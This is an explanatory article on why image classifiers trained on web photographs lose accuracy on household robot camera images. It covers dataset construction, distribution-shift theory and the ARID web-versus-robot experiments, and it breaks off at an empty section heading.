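# From web photographs to robot cameras: why image classifiers lose accuracy in homes

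## How web photographs and robot images are made

An image classifier is a computer program that names what a picture shows, such as a mug, a stapler or a banana. Engineers make one by training a neural network on a large collection of pictures with known names, adjusting the network's internal numbers a little at a time until its answers mostly match those names. Nearly all the large collections come from the web. Builders of household robots usually start from classifiers trained on web images too because, as Loghmani, Caputo and Vincze (2017) point out in *Recognizing Objects In-the-wild*, these images are abundant, while robots are expensive and recording with them takes time. These classifiers identify fewer objects correctly in homes than in web photographs, and one reason may be that the two kinds of picture are made differently.

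A typical web photograph of a mug shows it side-on in the middle of the picture, with its handle visible, in good light and with little around it. A robot moving past the same mug on a kitchen table might capture it near the edge of the frame, a few dozen pixels wide, half hidden by a cereal box, with its handle on the far side and a bright window behind it. If the robot is turning at the time, the image will also be slightly blurred.

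A *web photograph* is any image collected from search engines or photo-sharing sites, and a person usually chose its framing. A *robot image* is a frame from a robot's camera, and no person composed it.

### Classifiers, detectors and how to score them

For each picture, a classifier computes a score for every category on its list and answers with the highest-scoring one. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of test pictures for which that answer is the correct label. Top-5 accuracy is less strict and counts a picture as correct if the correct label is among the five highest-scoring categories. ImageNet, the project behind the best-known web collection, allowed five guesses in its 2012 competition because its photographs may contain other objects that nobody labelled.

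Scores on different lists of categories aren't directly comparable, since blind guessing gets 10% on a list of ten and 0.1% on a list of a thousand. How a loss is stated also matters, because a fall from 80% to 60% is 20 percentage points but 25% in relative terms.

A *category* is a kind of object, such as a mug, and an *instance* is one physical object, such as a particular mug with a chipped rim. A classifier that correctly names new pictures of a familiar mug may still fail on a mug that was not in its training pictures, so researchers have to specify whether a test uses familiar instances or new ones.

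A robot's camera frame usually contains many objects, so a single name for the whole frame is not much use. A *detector* finds objects in the frame and draws a box around each. Software can then cut out the boxed part, called the *crop*, and pass it to a classifier. A box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover together.

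Robot builders can use a web-trained classifier *off the shelf*, with no further training on images from the robot, or *fine-tune* it by continuing its training on images from the place where it will work. Some newer models do *zero-shot classification*, which means they match a picture to category names written as text and need no training on that particular list of categories. In each case, a natural baseline is *same-source accuracy*, the score when the training and test images came from the same collecting process. Researchers call a difference between the mix of images in training and the mix in use a *distribution shift*.

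### Collecting ImageNet

For most of the 2010s, nearly all image classifiers were trained on ImageNet. D'Innocente, Carlucci and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging between Computer and Robot Vision through Data Augmentation*, wrote that the overwhelming majority of deep recognition networks were trained on it, by which they meant its competition set of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. Each step in ImageNet's construction removed something that a robot will later encounter.

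*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) started with names from WordNet, a lexical database that groups words of the same meaning into sets, including about 80,000 sets of nouns. The 2009 version covered 5,247 of these sets with 3.2 million images. Starting with names leaves out anything without a noun of its own, such as the tangle of cables behind a television or the torn-off corner of a packet. About a fifth of the sets also ended up with very few images, either because the web had few or because a picture can't really show the concept, as with "two-year-old horse".

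Deng and colleagues then sent each category name and its synonyms to several image search engines. The engines returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team ran more queries that added words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average. They needed that many because only around 10% of search results showed what the team had searched for.

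The search is probably the strictest filter, although nobody designed it as one. For a picture to come up under "mug", someone had to take it and put it online, and something on the page had to connect it with the word. The supply was enormous (Deng and colleagues put the photo-sharing site Flickr alone at more than 3 billion photos), but people seldom photograph the mug at the far end of the table, and when they do so by accident, they don't caption the picture "mug".

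Deng and colleagues then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to check the candidate images. They showed workers a definition and a batch of images, and asked whether each image contained the object. They told workers to accept images regardless of occlusion (something hiding part of the object), clutter or the number of objects. ImageNet's makers were trying to avoid a collection of catalogue shots, though people often describe the dataset that way.

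The voting rule, however, kept only images in which several strangers could recognize the object from that one picture. For each category, at least ten workers voted on an initial sample, and the team used those votes to estimate how far to trust a given tally. Two yes votes and no dissent meant a 97% chance that a "cat" image was good, but only 83% for "Burmese cat". Workers kept voting on the remaining images until the confidence passed a set threshold. Independent checkers found 99.7% of the labels correct across 80 sampled categories. An image of a mug that looks like a brown smudge would presumably fail the vote, and images like that are common among those taken by robots.

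Deng and colleagues tested how varied ImageNet's images are. They averaged all the images in a category and measured the file size of the average after lossless compression, reasoning that varied images average to a grey blur, which compresses well. For the four animal categories they show, ImageNet was more varied by this measure than Caltech-101, an older set. But Caltech-101 also came from web searches, so the comparison can't detect a kind of view missing from both sets.

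The newest classifiers learn from much larger collections of captioned web images, often without human votes on the labels, but these collections still contain only pictures that somebody put online.

### What a robot records

A robot's camera runs and captures whatever is in front of it, without anyone judging whether the picture is any good.

A robot's design fixes the height of its camera, which affects the angle from which it sees objects. A camera 1.2 m above the floor looks down on a mug on a 75 cm table at about 13 degrees from two metres away and about 42 degrees from half a metre. It records nearly a side view from across the room and mostly the rim and the inside from close up. A camera on a robot vacuum cleaner, 10 cm off the floor, records the underside of the table.

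A robot's route determines the rest of its camera's viewpoint, including the distance to objects. To record ARID, a set of robot images of everyday objects, Loghmani and colleagues had a wheeled robot patrol four fixed stopping points and sweep its camera sideways at each, recording at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second. The stopping points were set for the patrol, not to give a good view of any particular object. A robot on an errand also sees objects from positions that weren't chosen for viewing them.

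Robot cameras usually set exposure automatically. If a camera does this based on the brightness of the whole frame, a mug in front of a window will look too dark. A photographer would have moved or turned on a lamp. Movement also blurs the image.

In the last step, the robot's software crops the object out of the image, which adds errors. D'Innocente and colleagues describe robots that do this with automatic segmentation, which separates an object from its background. The crops often show the object at an odd angle or scale, or only part of it. In ARID, people drew the boxes by hand, and only around objects they could still make out. Scores on ARID's crops therefore measure how well a classifier works with a nearly perfect detector, which no working robot has.

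### An 8 cm mug in pixels

How small objects get in a robot's frame is a matter of geometry. A camera has a focal length that one can express in pixels, $f$. An object of width $w$ at distance $d$, near the middle of the picture, spans about $f \times w / d$ pixels. For a picture $W$ pixels wide with a horizontal field of view $\theta$,

$$f = \frac{W/2}{\tan(\theta/2)}$$

With $W = 640$ and $\theta = 58°$, this gives $320 / 0.554$, or about 577 pixels. An 8 cm mug then spans 92 pixels at half a metre, 46 at one metre, 23 at two metres and 15 at three.

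The 58-degree horizontal field of view is that of the Asus Xtion, the family of cameras that Loghmani and colleagues used. ASUS's quick start guide gives 58 degrees horizontally, 45 vertically and 70 diagonally, and *A Comprehensive Characterization of the Asus Xtion Pro depth sensor* gives the same horizontal and vertical angles for the Pro model. The three angles are consistent, since a focal length of 577 pixels on a 640 by 480 picture implies 45.1 degrees vertically and 69.4 diagonally. ASUS also gives an operating range of 0.8 to 3.5 m, so half a metre is closer than the specified minimum. At 0.8 m the mug spans 58 pixels.

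The guide lists only a depth sensor, and a classifier normally works on the colour picture, but this makes little difference to the mug's width in pixels. A forum post, *Default calibration file for Asus Xtion Pro Live*, gives a default focal length of 570.3 pixels for the colour camera of a sister model. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) calibrated the colour cameras of the Kinects (similar devices from Microsoft) that it used for two sets of recordings and got 517 and 521 pixels, a field of view of about 63 degrees. With those cameras, the mug at three metres is 14 pixels wide instead of 15.

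Classifiers take input of a fixed size. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, takes patches of 227 by 227 pixels in the set-up of D'Innocente and colleagues. Software therefore has to enlarge a square crop 15 pixels wide about fifteenfold in each direction, which spreads 225 recorded pixels over more than 51,000 without adding detail.

The same focal length also determines the amount of motion blur. At 30 frames a second, the shutter can stay open for up to a thirtieth of a second. A camera panning at 30 degrees a second turns one degree in that time, which shifts the image by ten pixels. That shift is a ninth of the mug's width at half a metre and two thirds of its width at three metres.

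### Where the two kinds of picture differ

| | Web photograph | Robot image |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The photographer points the camera at the object | The object falls anywhere, sometimes across the edge |
| Viewpoint | Usually a familiar, informative side | Whatever height and route produce |
| Object size | A large share of the picture | Often a few dozen pixels |
| Occlusion | Some, but voters could still name the object | Any amount |
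| Clutter | Usually few other things | Whatever is on the table |
| Background | New in nearly every picture | The same few rooms |
| Lighting | A person chose it or put up with it | Time of day, lamps, windows |
| Sharpness | People tend to discard blurred shots | Blur from motion, coarse detail at a distance |
| Instances and views | Many objects, about one view of each | Few objects, hundreds of views of each |

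According to ImageNet's analysis of its 2012 competition set, the box around the labelled object covers 35.8% of the picture on average, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 categories. If the mug's box is square, it covers 2.8% of the robot's frame at half a metre and 0.08% at three metres. The robot would have to bring its camera within 14 cm of the mug for the box to cover 35.8%. Object sizes in ImageNet vary widely, however. Basketballs and ping-pong balls cover only 2% of their pictures, so small objects do appear in web photographs, but rarely.

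ImageNet also measured how predictable an object's position is. The test places the box from one photograph of a category over another photograph of the same category and counts a success if it overlaps the object there by at least half. This blind guess succeeds 20.8% of the time in ImageNet, against 8.8% in PASCAL VOC. The high rate reflects photographers' habit of centring objects and filling the frame with them.

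The evidence on clutter is weaker. ImageNet averages 1.59 labelled objects per picture, while ARID has over 120,000 boxes on a little over 6,000 frames, or about 20 per frame. But ImageNet's boxes mark only objects of the picture's own category, while ARID's mark every object from its set, so a kitchen photograph in ImageNet may contain many unboxed objects. Some of the tenfold difference is real, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

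The last row of the table may matter as much as any other. ARID's 120,000 boxes show 153 physical objects, close to 800 boxes each. JHUIT-50, a set of tools and other objects that researchers recorded by moving a camera around each one, has almost 15,000 images of 50 objects. In a web collection, nearly every picture can show a different object. Ten thousand robot images of three mugs give a lot of information about those three but little about how other mugs look.

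The descriptions seem to conflict only on background, mostly because they refer to different kinds of robot image. D'Innocente and colleagues write that background is the main source of noise in web images, while robot images, which in their case are crops of single objects, show little of it and have the object zoomed in or off-centre. Loghmani and colleagues describe a robot's view of a whole scene, and they list changing backgrounds and clutter among the things that make robot images hard. The same object can be too small in the full view and, after a bad crop, too large to fit in the cropped image.

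No comparable measurements exist for lighting and viewpoint. Loghmani and colleagues considered isolating the effects of lighting, viewpoint and background in ARID, but judged it impractical in footage they had recorded without controlling conditions.

### Dataset bias

Researchers knew that web image collections were biased well before they compared them with robot images. The standard account, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), starts with a game in which players see a few pictures and name the dataset they came from. Most people in Torralba and Efros's laboratories got more than 75% right. A simple classifier trained on 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets got 39% right, compared with 8% for guessing, and was still improving as they added training images.

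Some of that is unsurprising, since one dataset was collected to show street scenes and another to show single objects. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from five datasets. The classifier identified the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars differed between datasets. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and LabelMe often had small objects in front of the car.

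Still, a classifier may win this game by detecting some trace unrelated to recognising cars. The game therefore shows that collections differ, but not that the difference lowers accuracy.

In a second test, Torralba and Efros measured how much worse classifiers do on datasets they weren't trained on. They trained a classifier to find cars on each of six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. The score was average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the others, a relative fall of 48%. The classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57.4% to 34.4%. These drops occurred between datasets that came mostly from the internet, with no robot images involved.

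The ImageNet classifier for "person" scored higher on other datasets (33.9% on average) than on ImageNet's own test images (20.7%), because two of the other datasets, Caltech-101 and MSRC, are easy. Even on those two, classifiers trained on the matching dataset did better, scoring 99.6% against 76.7% on Caltech-101 and 78.4% against 61.0% on MSRC. A change in score between two sets of images therefore reflects both how badly the training images match the test images and how hard the test images are. Separating the two effects requires also training a classifier on the second set. The same applies to any comparison between web photographs and robot images.

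Torralba and Efros also measured the mismatch by estimating how many training examples from one dataset are as useful as one from another. On the PASCAL VOC test, a car example from ImageNet was worth 0.40 of a PASCAL example, and one from LabelMe was worth 0.26. They judged existing datasets "better than nothing, but not by much" for training real-world systems. They tested two object types with the hand-designed image features of the time, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current networks.

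Torralba and Efros proposed four sources of bias in image datasets. *Selection bias* comes from how pictures are chosen for the collection, for example by keyword search. *Capture bias* comes from how people take pictures. In a Google image search for mugs, almost all had the handle on the right. *Label bias* arises when people draw the line between categories differently, as with "grass" and "lawn". *Negative set bias* comes from a dataset's examples of what the object is not. When Torralba and Efros tested car detectors against non-cars pooled from all six datasets, the scores of those trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL VOC fell by between 16% and 20% in relative terms, while the score of the one trained on ImageNet did not fall. They credit this to the great variety of negatives in ImageNet.

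A robot's recordings avoid the photographer's habits, but they have a capture bias too, because they come from one camera height and a handful of rooms. Torralba and Efros concede that no one can measure bias in absolute terms, because that would require turning the real visual world into a dataset, which would have its own biases. They also partly accept the objection that the algorithms are at fault, since people grow up in narrow surroundings and still learn to see well. But they reply that if a dataset defines a car as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family sedan from the side.

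## What statistical theory says about training on one kind of image and testing on another

If a classifier is trained on web photographs, its accuracy on test photographs from the same source predicts how often it will be right on more of them. Predicting its accuracy in a kitchen requires a further assumption about how kitchen images relate to web photographs, and most of the theory is about which assumption to make.

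Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability of drawing image $x$ with correct label $y$ from the web collection, and $q(x,y)$ the probability of the same pair among the images a robot records in homes. A classifier $f$ has an *expected error* under each distribution:

$$\varepsilon_p(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim p}[f(x) \neq y], \qquad \varepsilon_q(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim q}[f(x) \neq y]$$

Training lowers $\varepsilon_p$, and a held-out set of web photographs measures it. The robot's owner lives with $\varepsilon_q$.

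### What can change between the web and a home

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists the standard kinds of shift according to which part of the distribution changes.

In *covariate shift*, the kinds of images change between training and testing, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. For example, a robot may see a mug from above, half hidden behind a cereal box, and anyone looking at the frame would still call it a mug.

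In *class-prior shift*, the category frequencies change. A web collection may hold as many accordions as mugs, while a home has thirty mugs and no accordion. A classifier trained on equal numbers of each will label unclear pictures "accordion" too often.

In *class-posterior shift*, the same label covers different objects in training and testing. Suppose a wide soup mug is a "cup" in the web collection but a "bowl" to the household. The classifier then gets the object wrong however sharp the picture is.

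A home can change all of these at once. Fang and colleagues call this joint shift and consider it the hardest case. Each kind of change has a different remedy. If an engineer knows how common each category is in the home, rescaling the classifier's scores can correct for the difference in frequencies. If the labels change, the engineer may need new labelled images.

### Accuracy as a sum over viewing conditions

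Covariate shift is easier to reason about if we sort the images into viewing conditions. Deployment accuracy is then the share of each condition, $q(c)$, times the accuracy within it, $a_q(c)$, added up:

$$\text{acc}_q(f) = \sum_c q(c)\, a_q(c)$$

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Condition | Share of web photographs | Share of robot images | Accuracy if training covered the home's views | Accuracy if it did not |
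|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close and clear | 85% | 30% | 90% | 85% |
| Small in the frame | 10% | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| Partly hidden | 5% | 30% | 50% | 35% |

On web photographs this classifier scores 0.85 × 90 + 0.10 × 60 + 0.05 × 50 = 85%. With the robot's mix of conditions and the same accuracy in each, it scores 66%. It loses 19 percentage points only because hard conditions are more common.

Accuracy can also fall within a condition. For example, the partly hidden mugs in the web photographs may have been behind people's fingers, so the classifier was never trained on mugs behind cereal boxes. With the accuracies in the last column, the score in the home drops another 12 points, to 54%.

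How the 31-point drop divides between the mix of conditions and the gaps in training depends on which change comes first. If the mix changes first, it accounts for 19 points and the gaps for 12. If accuracy within each condition falls first, while the web mix is still in place, the score goes from 85% to 78.5%, so the gaps account for 6.5 points and the mix for 24.5.

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) compare accuracies on a shared mix of conditions, so they don't have to choose an order. The mix weights each condition in proportion to $p(c)q(c)/(p(c)+q(c))$, so a condition counts heavily only if both collections have plenty of it. With their method, they would attribute 6.9 points of the accuracy drop in the invented numbers to hard but familiar conditions becoming more common, 8.6 to lower accuracy within conditions, and 15.5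 to conditions that were rare in training. They admit that the boundary between familiar and rare conditions is somewhat arbitrary.

Real images don't come sorted by condition, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell the two collections apart and treat the images it can't place confidently as shared. They tested this on census records and satellite images. With robot images, the method may have few shared images to compare, because the second classifier could recognise nearly every robot frame.

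### Reweighting web photographs

If only the mix has changed, one can predict accuracy in the home from labelled web photographs, by counting each photograph as many times as its kind is over-represented in the home. This is *importance weighting*:

$$\varepsilon_q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\,w(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\,\big], \qquad w(x,y) = \frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the invented example, a web photograph of a small object gets a weight of 0.40/0.10 = 4, one of a partly hidden object gets 6, and a close, clear one gets about 0.35. The weighted score on web photographs is 66%, which is correct if accuracy within each condition stays the same. If accuracy falls as in the last column, the estimate is still 66%, which is 12 points too high. Engineers can also use the weights in training, so that mistakes on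 small and partly hidden objects count more.

A robot vacuum cleaner also records views from underneath. Suppose these make up a fifth of the robot's images and none of the web photographs, and that the classifier gets 20% of them right and 66% of the rest. The weight for such a view is 0.2/0, which is undefined, and there is no web photograph to apply it to. The weighted errors on the web photographs add up to 0.8 × 34% = 27.2%, while the true error on the robot's images is 27.2% + 0.2 × 80% = 43.2%.

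Fang and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is below the true loss for every classifier whenever deployment includes cases that the training data lack, provided the loss is always positive. They fix this by adding labelled examples of the missing cases to the training data. For a household robot, somebody would have to record and label views from underneath.

Conditions that are merely rare on the web also make the estimate less reliable. If 10 of 10,000 web photographs show an object from below, but a fifth of the robot's images do, each of those ten photographs gets a weight of 200, and together they determine a fifth of the estimate. *Mandoline* (2021), a paper on evaluating models under distribution shift, includes an experiment on artificial data with little overlap between the two distributions. A few examples got very high weights, and in the worst cases the weighted estimate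 was less accurate than the unweighted one.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Without labels from the home, one can still ask how bad the error could get. The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, for problems with two categories, such as "mug" and "not a mug". Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that the training method chooses from. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

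$$\varepsilon_q(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_p(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2u)+\log(2/\delta)}{u}} + \lambda$$

The term $\varepsilon_p(h)$ is the ordinary error on web photographs.

The divergence $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how much the two kinds of image differ for classifiers in $H$. Two classifiers may disagree more often on one kind of image than on the other, and the divergence is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate across all pairs in $H$. It can be estimated from unlabelled images because measuring disagreement does not require labels.

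The square root term accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from only $u$ images of each kind. It grows with $v$, the VC dimension of $H$, which is the largest number of images that classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way.

Finally, $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of error on web photographs and error on robot images that a single classifier can achieve. If the web collection and the household use different definitions of a mug, $\lambda$ is large, and training on web photographs can't be expected to work.

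The proof compares $h$ with this best joint classifier. On robot images, $h$ can be wrong only where it disagrees with the joint classifier or where the joint classifier is wrong. The rate at which the two disagree on robot images differs from their rate on web photographs by at most half the divergence.

The bound rarely predicts the size of a real drop. It covers the worst pair of classifiers in $H$, so a drop of 2 points and a drop of 40 can both satisfy it. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, note that such bounds are usually vacuous in practice, and always are when the available classifiers can separate the two kinds of image perfectly. Half the divergence is then 1, and the bound allows an error of 100% or more. A large network could probably separate web photographs from one robot's recordings by the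 rooms alone. With $v$ and $u$ both at a million, the sampling term alone is about 22, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Measuring $\lambda$ also requires labelled images from the home, and with those one could measure the drop directly.

Rosenfeld and Garg offer a tighter alternative. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on the original kind of image and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new kind. The difference between the two disagreement rates is their estimate of how much the error could rise. They have to assume that the true labels don't produce a larger difference than the critic does. On their image benchmarks the bound almost always held, even when accuracy dropped by as much as 70%. Earlier methods for estimating accuracy without labels tended to overestimate it, especially when the shift was large.

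### The straight line between ordinary and shifted accuracy

Measured accuracies are much more regular than one would expect from these bounds. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on several sets of shifted images. One was ImageNetV2, a newer test set made by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure. The 78 models with standard training all scored lower on it than on the original test set, but the original score predicted the new one almost perfectly ($r^2$ = 1.00). On ObjectNet, a set of household photographs, the fit was nearly as good ($r^2$ = 0.95).

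Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended this to more than 3,000 models and further kinds of image. They first stretched both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, because accuracies squeezed between 0 and 100% can't follow a straight line for long. The relation is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_q) \approx k\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_p) + b$$

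The test on wildlife camera traps is the closest to a robot's situation, since nobody composes the pictures in either case. For traps in new locations, $r^2$ was 0.88 among models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 among models trained only on camera-trap images.

Miller and colleagues give a simplified model of why a line might appear. In it, the images of two categories form two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The classifier's accuracy depends on how many standard deviations the centre of a cloud lies from the boundary. A shift moves the centres closer together, widens the clouds and nudges the centres in a random direction. With so many dimensions, the random nudge is almost always nearly parallel to the boundary and has little effect on accuracy. Every classifier's distance therefore shrinks by about the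 same factor. If that factor is 0.7, accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% become 72%, 82% and 88%.

The line makes it possible to tell a robust model from one that is merely accurate. Taori and colleagues define *effective robustness* as

$$\text{ER}(f) = \text{acc}_q(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_p(f))$$

where $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from the ordinary one. In their example, one model goes from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. If the line predicted 70% and 78% (invented figures), the effective robustness of the models would be +5 and −2 points, although the second scores higher on the shifted images. Most of the techniques for improving robustness that they tested gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes did, but the gains were small.

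Miller and colleagues also used the line to separate the effect of a mismatch between training and test images from the effect of harder test images. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, lose accuracy on reproductions of its test set. Training only on ImageNet should give a model no particular advantage on the original test set, and models trained this way lost less accuracy, though still some. The drop therefore seems to come partly from fitting the original collection and partly from the new images being harder.

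A robot builder can't use any of this to predict how much accuracy will drop in a new setting. Someone must first test many models on labelled images from that setting to find the line relating accuracy there to accuracy on the original images.

### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues already found exceptions. On microscope images of tumour tissue, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation ($r^2$ = 0.44), but noise with the same statistical structure as the images left it mostly intact ($r^2$ = 0.93).

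Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where the relation reverses, and models with higher ordinary accuracy have lower accuracy on shifted data. In such cases, anyone who picks the model with the highest ordinary accuracy will miss the one that does best on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues produced the reversal by adding wrong labels to training sets of coloured digits and satellite images. On the satellite images, the reversal disappeared when they stopped training before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

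The most important result for robots comes from Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched shifted test sets for groups of images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. In a set of camera-trap pictures, the correlation across models between accuracy at familiar locations and accuracy at a new one was 0.89. On a subset of up to 1,000 pictures, about 16% of the total, it was −0.77. This subset includes partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the remaining pictures include centred bobcats in daylight.

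A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, but Salaudeen and colleagues checked the subsets on models they had not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images misclassified most often showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The subsets ranged from 6% of a set of sketches to about three quarters of a set of chest X-rays. If most views in a home resemble the images in such a subset, choosing the classifier with the best web score could be a mistake.

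In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new kinds of images partly reflects the choice of test sets. A classifier may rely on a misleading cue, such as the wooden table under most mugs in web photographs. They show that a test set that reliably exposes such reliance should not produce a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies, yet most popular test sets do.

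### Why many frames of few objects are weak evidence

Checking any of these relations requires labelled robot images, and robots record images in long runs of nearly identical frames. A classifier that mistakes a mug for a bowl in one frame will probably make the same mistake in the next.

Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, the factor by which such repetition inflates the variance of an average. For $m$ frames of each object and a correlation $\rho$ between the results on any two frames of the same object, it is

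$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If a test set has 50 objects with 200 frames each, and the correlation between frames of the same object is 0.5 (a figure chosen for illustration), the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5. The 10,000 frames then provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. At a measured accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points. Treating the frames as independent would give a margin of about 0.9 points.

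More frames of the same objects barely help. Cutting the frames per object from 200 to 20 leaves 1,000 frames, which are still equivalent to about 95 independent ones, and 50 objects can't provide the equivalent of more than 100 however many frames are taken. Spreading the original 10,000 frames over 500 objects would make them equivalent to about 950. Under the same formula and assumed correlation, ARID's 120,000 boxes around 153 objects are equivalent to about 300 independent ones.

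Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the objects are independent. Fifty objects in one kitchen share its lamps, its table and the robot's route, and adding more objects would still sample only one home. An experiment by Miller and colleagues is consistent with this. When they filled a CIFAR-10 test set with altered copies of a few images, accuracy on shifted images became much more erratic from model to model. Doing the same to the training set had a much smaller effect.

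## The same categories in web photographs and robot images

The most direct way to measure the drop is to test one network on the same categories in both web photographs and robot images. Two groups published such tests in 2017. Their networks date from 2012 to 2016, so the scores are a poor guide to how accurate a robot's classifier would be today. But both groups also trained networks on robot images, which shows how much of the lost accuracy is recovered when the training images resemble the test images.

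### ARID and its web counterpart

Loghmani and colleagues gave ARID the same 51 categories as an older collection, the Washington RGB-D Object Dataset. The categories include fruit, packaged food, tools and containers. ARID has 153 objects, three from each category.

The team recorded ten sessions of about an hour each, on different days and at different times of day to vary the light. In each session they spread 30 or 31 objects around the area the robot patrolled and moved them at random between patrol loops. Each object appeared in two sessions on average. The team labelled only every fifth frame, and if an object was partly hidden, they drew the box around the visible part.

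For comparison, the researchers collected 50,547 web photographs of the same 51 categories from Google, Yahoo, Bing and Flickr. They expanded the search terms automatically to get more varied pictures, then removed the wrong results by hand. They used the Washington collection as a third set, which shows 300 objects, one at a time, on a turntable at a fixed distance from the camera, with constant light and background.

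Loghmani and colleagues fine-tuned five networks already trained on ImageNet, using a separate copy for each of the three sets. Even the copies fine-tuned on robot images had therefore started from web photographs. To keep the sets about equal in size, the team used only 40,000 of ARID's crops. They held out one object per category when training and testing within ARID, and a quarter of the photographs for the web set.

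| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | ResNet-50 | Mean of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web photographs | Web photographs | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Web photographs | Robot images | 38.8% | 30.3% |
| Turntable images | Turntable images | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| Turntable images | Robot images | 33.7% | 28.1% |
| Robot images | Robot images | 54.0% | 47.6% |

Random guessing would score 2%. ResNet-50, the most accurate of the five classifiers on robot images, was 56.8 percentage points less accurate on them than on web photographs, a relative fall of 59%. The accuracy of the other four fell by between 63 and 67 points.

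The web scores were little help in picking a network for the robot. ResNet-18, a shallower network of the same design, scored 0.3 points below ResNet-50 on web photographs (95.3%) but 10.6 points below it on robot images (28.2%). When every network scores around 95% on web photographs, a better one can't score much higher. Five networks are too few to check whether the straight-line relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy holds here.

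The turntable images look more like the robot's images than web photographs do, but fine-tuning on web photographs gave higher accuracy on robot images for four of the five networks. The exception was CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. Loghmani and colleagues attribute the result to the variety of the web set, in which each photograph may show a different object, while some turntable categories have only three objects. That is plausible, but the turntable's unchanging light and background may matter as much.

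The 5.1 points that ResNet-50 gains from training on web photographs instead of turntable images is also a small difference. If ARID amounts to about 300 independent test images, as estimated earlier, a score near 35% has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points. The main drop in accuracy is about ten times that margin.

### How much of the drop robot training recovers

When Loghmani and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on robot images instead of web photographs, its accuracy on robot images rose from 38.8% to 54.0%. This recovered 15.2 of the 56.8 percentage points lost, or 27%. Across the five networks, the recovered share ranged from 25% to 31%.

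The mismatch between training and test images would account for about a quarter of the drop, and the greater difficulty of robot images for the rest, if 54.0% were the best accuracy that training on robot images could achieve. The best may be higher, because fine-tuning on ARID removed the mismatch but gave the network few objects to learn from. With one of the three objects in each category held out, it was fine-tuned on only two per category, or 102 in all, while the web set may contain tens of thousands.

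With more objects, training on robot images would presumably give higher accuracy, and every extra point would move from the "harder images" share of the drop to the "mismatch" share. If accuracy rose by 20 points, to 74.0%, the mismatch would account for 35.2 points of the drop and harder images for 21.6, which would reverse the conclusion. A gain of that size is plausible, since Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2017) reported one in *Are we done with object recognition?* when they increased the number of training objects per category from one to seven.

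This argument is limited because the turntable set is also short of objects. It has just under five training objects per category on average, and ResNet-50 still scores 87.6% on it. Unless going from five objects to two lowers accuracy drastically, a shortage of objects can't explain most of the remaining 41.6 points, and some of them must come from the robot's views being harder to classify.

In another respect, 54.0% is probably too high. Loghmani and colleagues tested on new objects, but in the same surroundings as the training objects, with the same lamps and camera. A robot delivered to a stranger's home wouldn't have that advantage.

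So for a robot that stays in the rooms where it was trained, the mismatch probably accounts for at least 15 of the 57 points, and harder images for at most 42. ARID has too few objects to narrow this down further.

### Small, partly hidden and crowded objects

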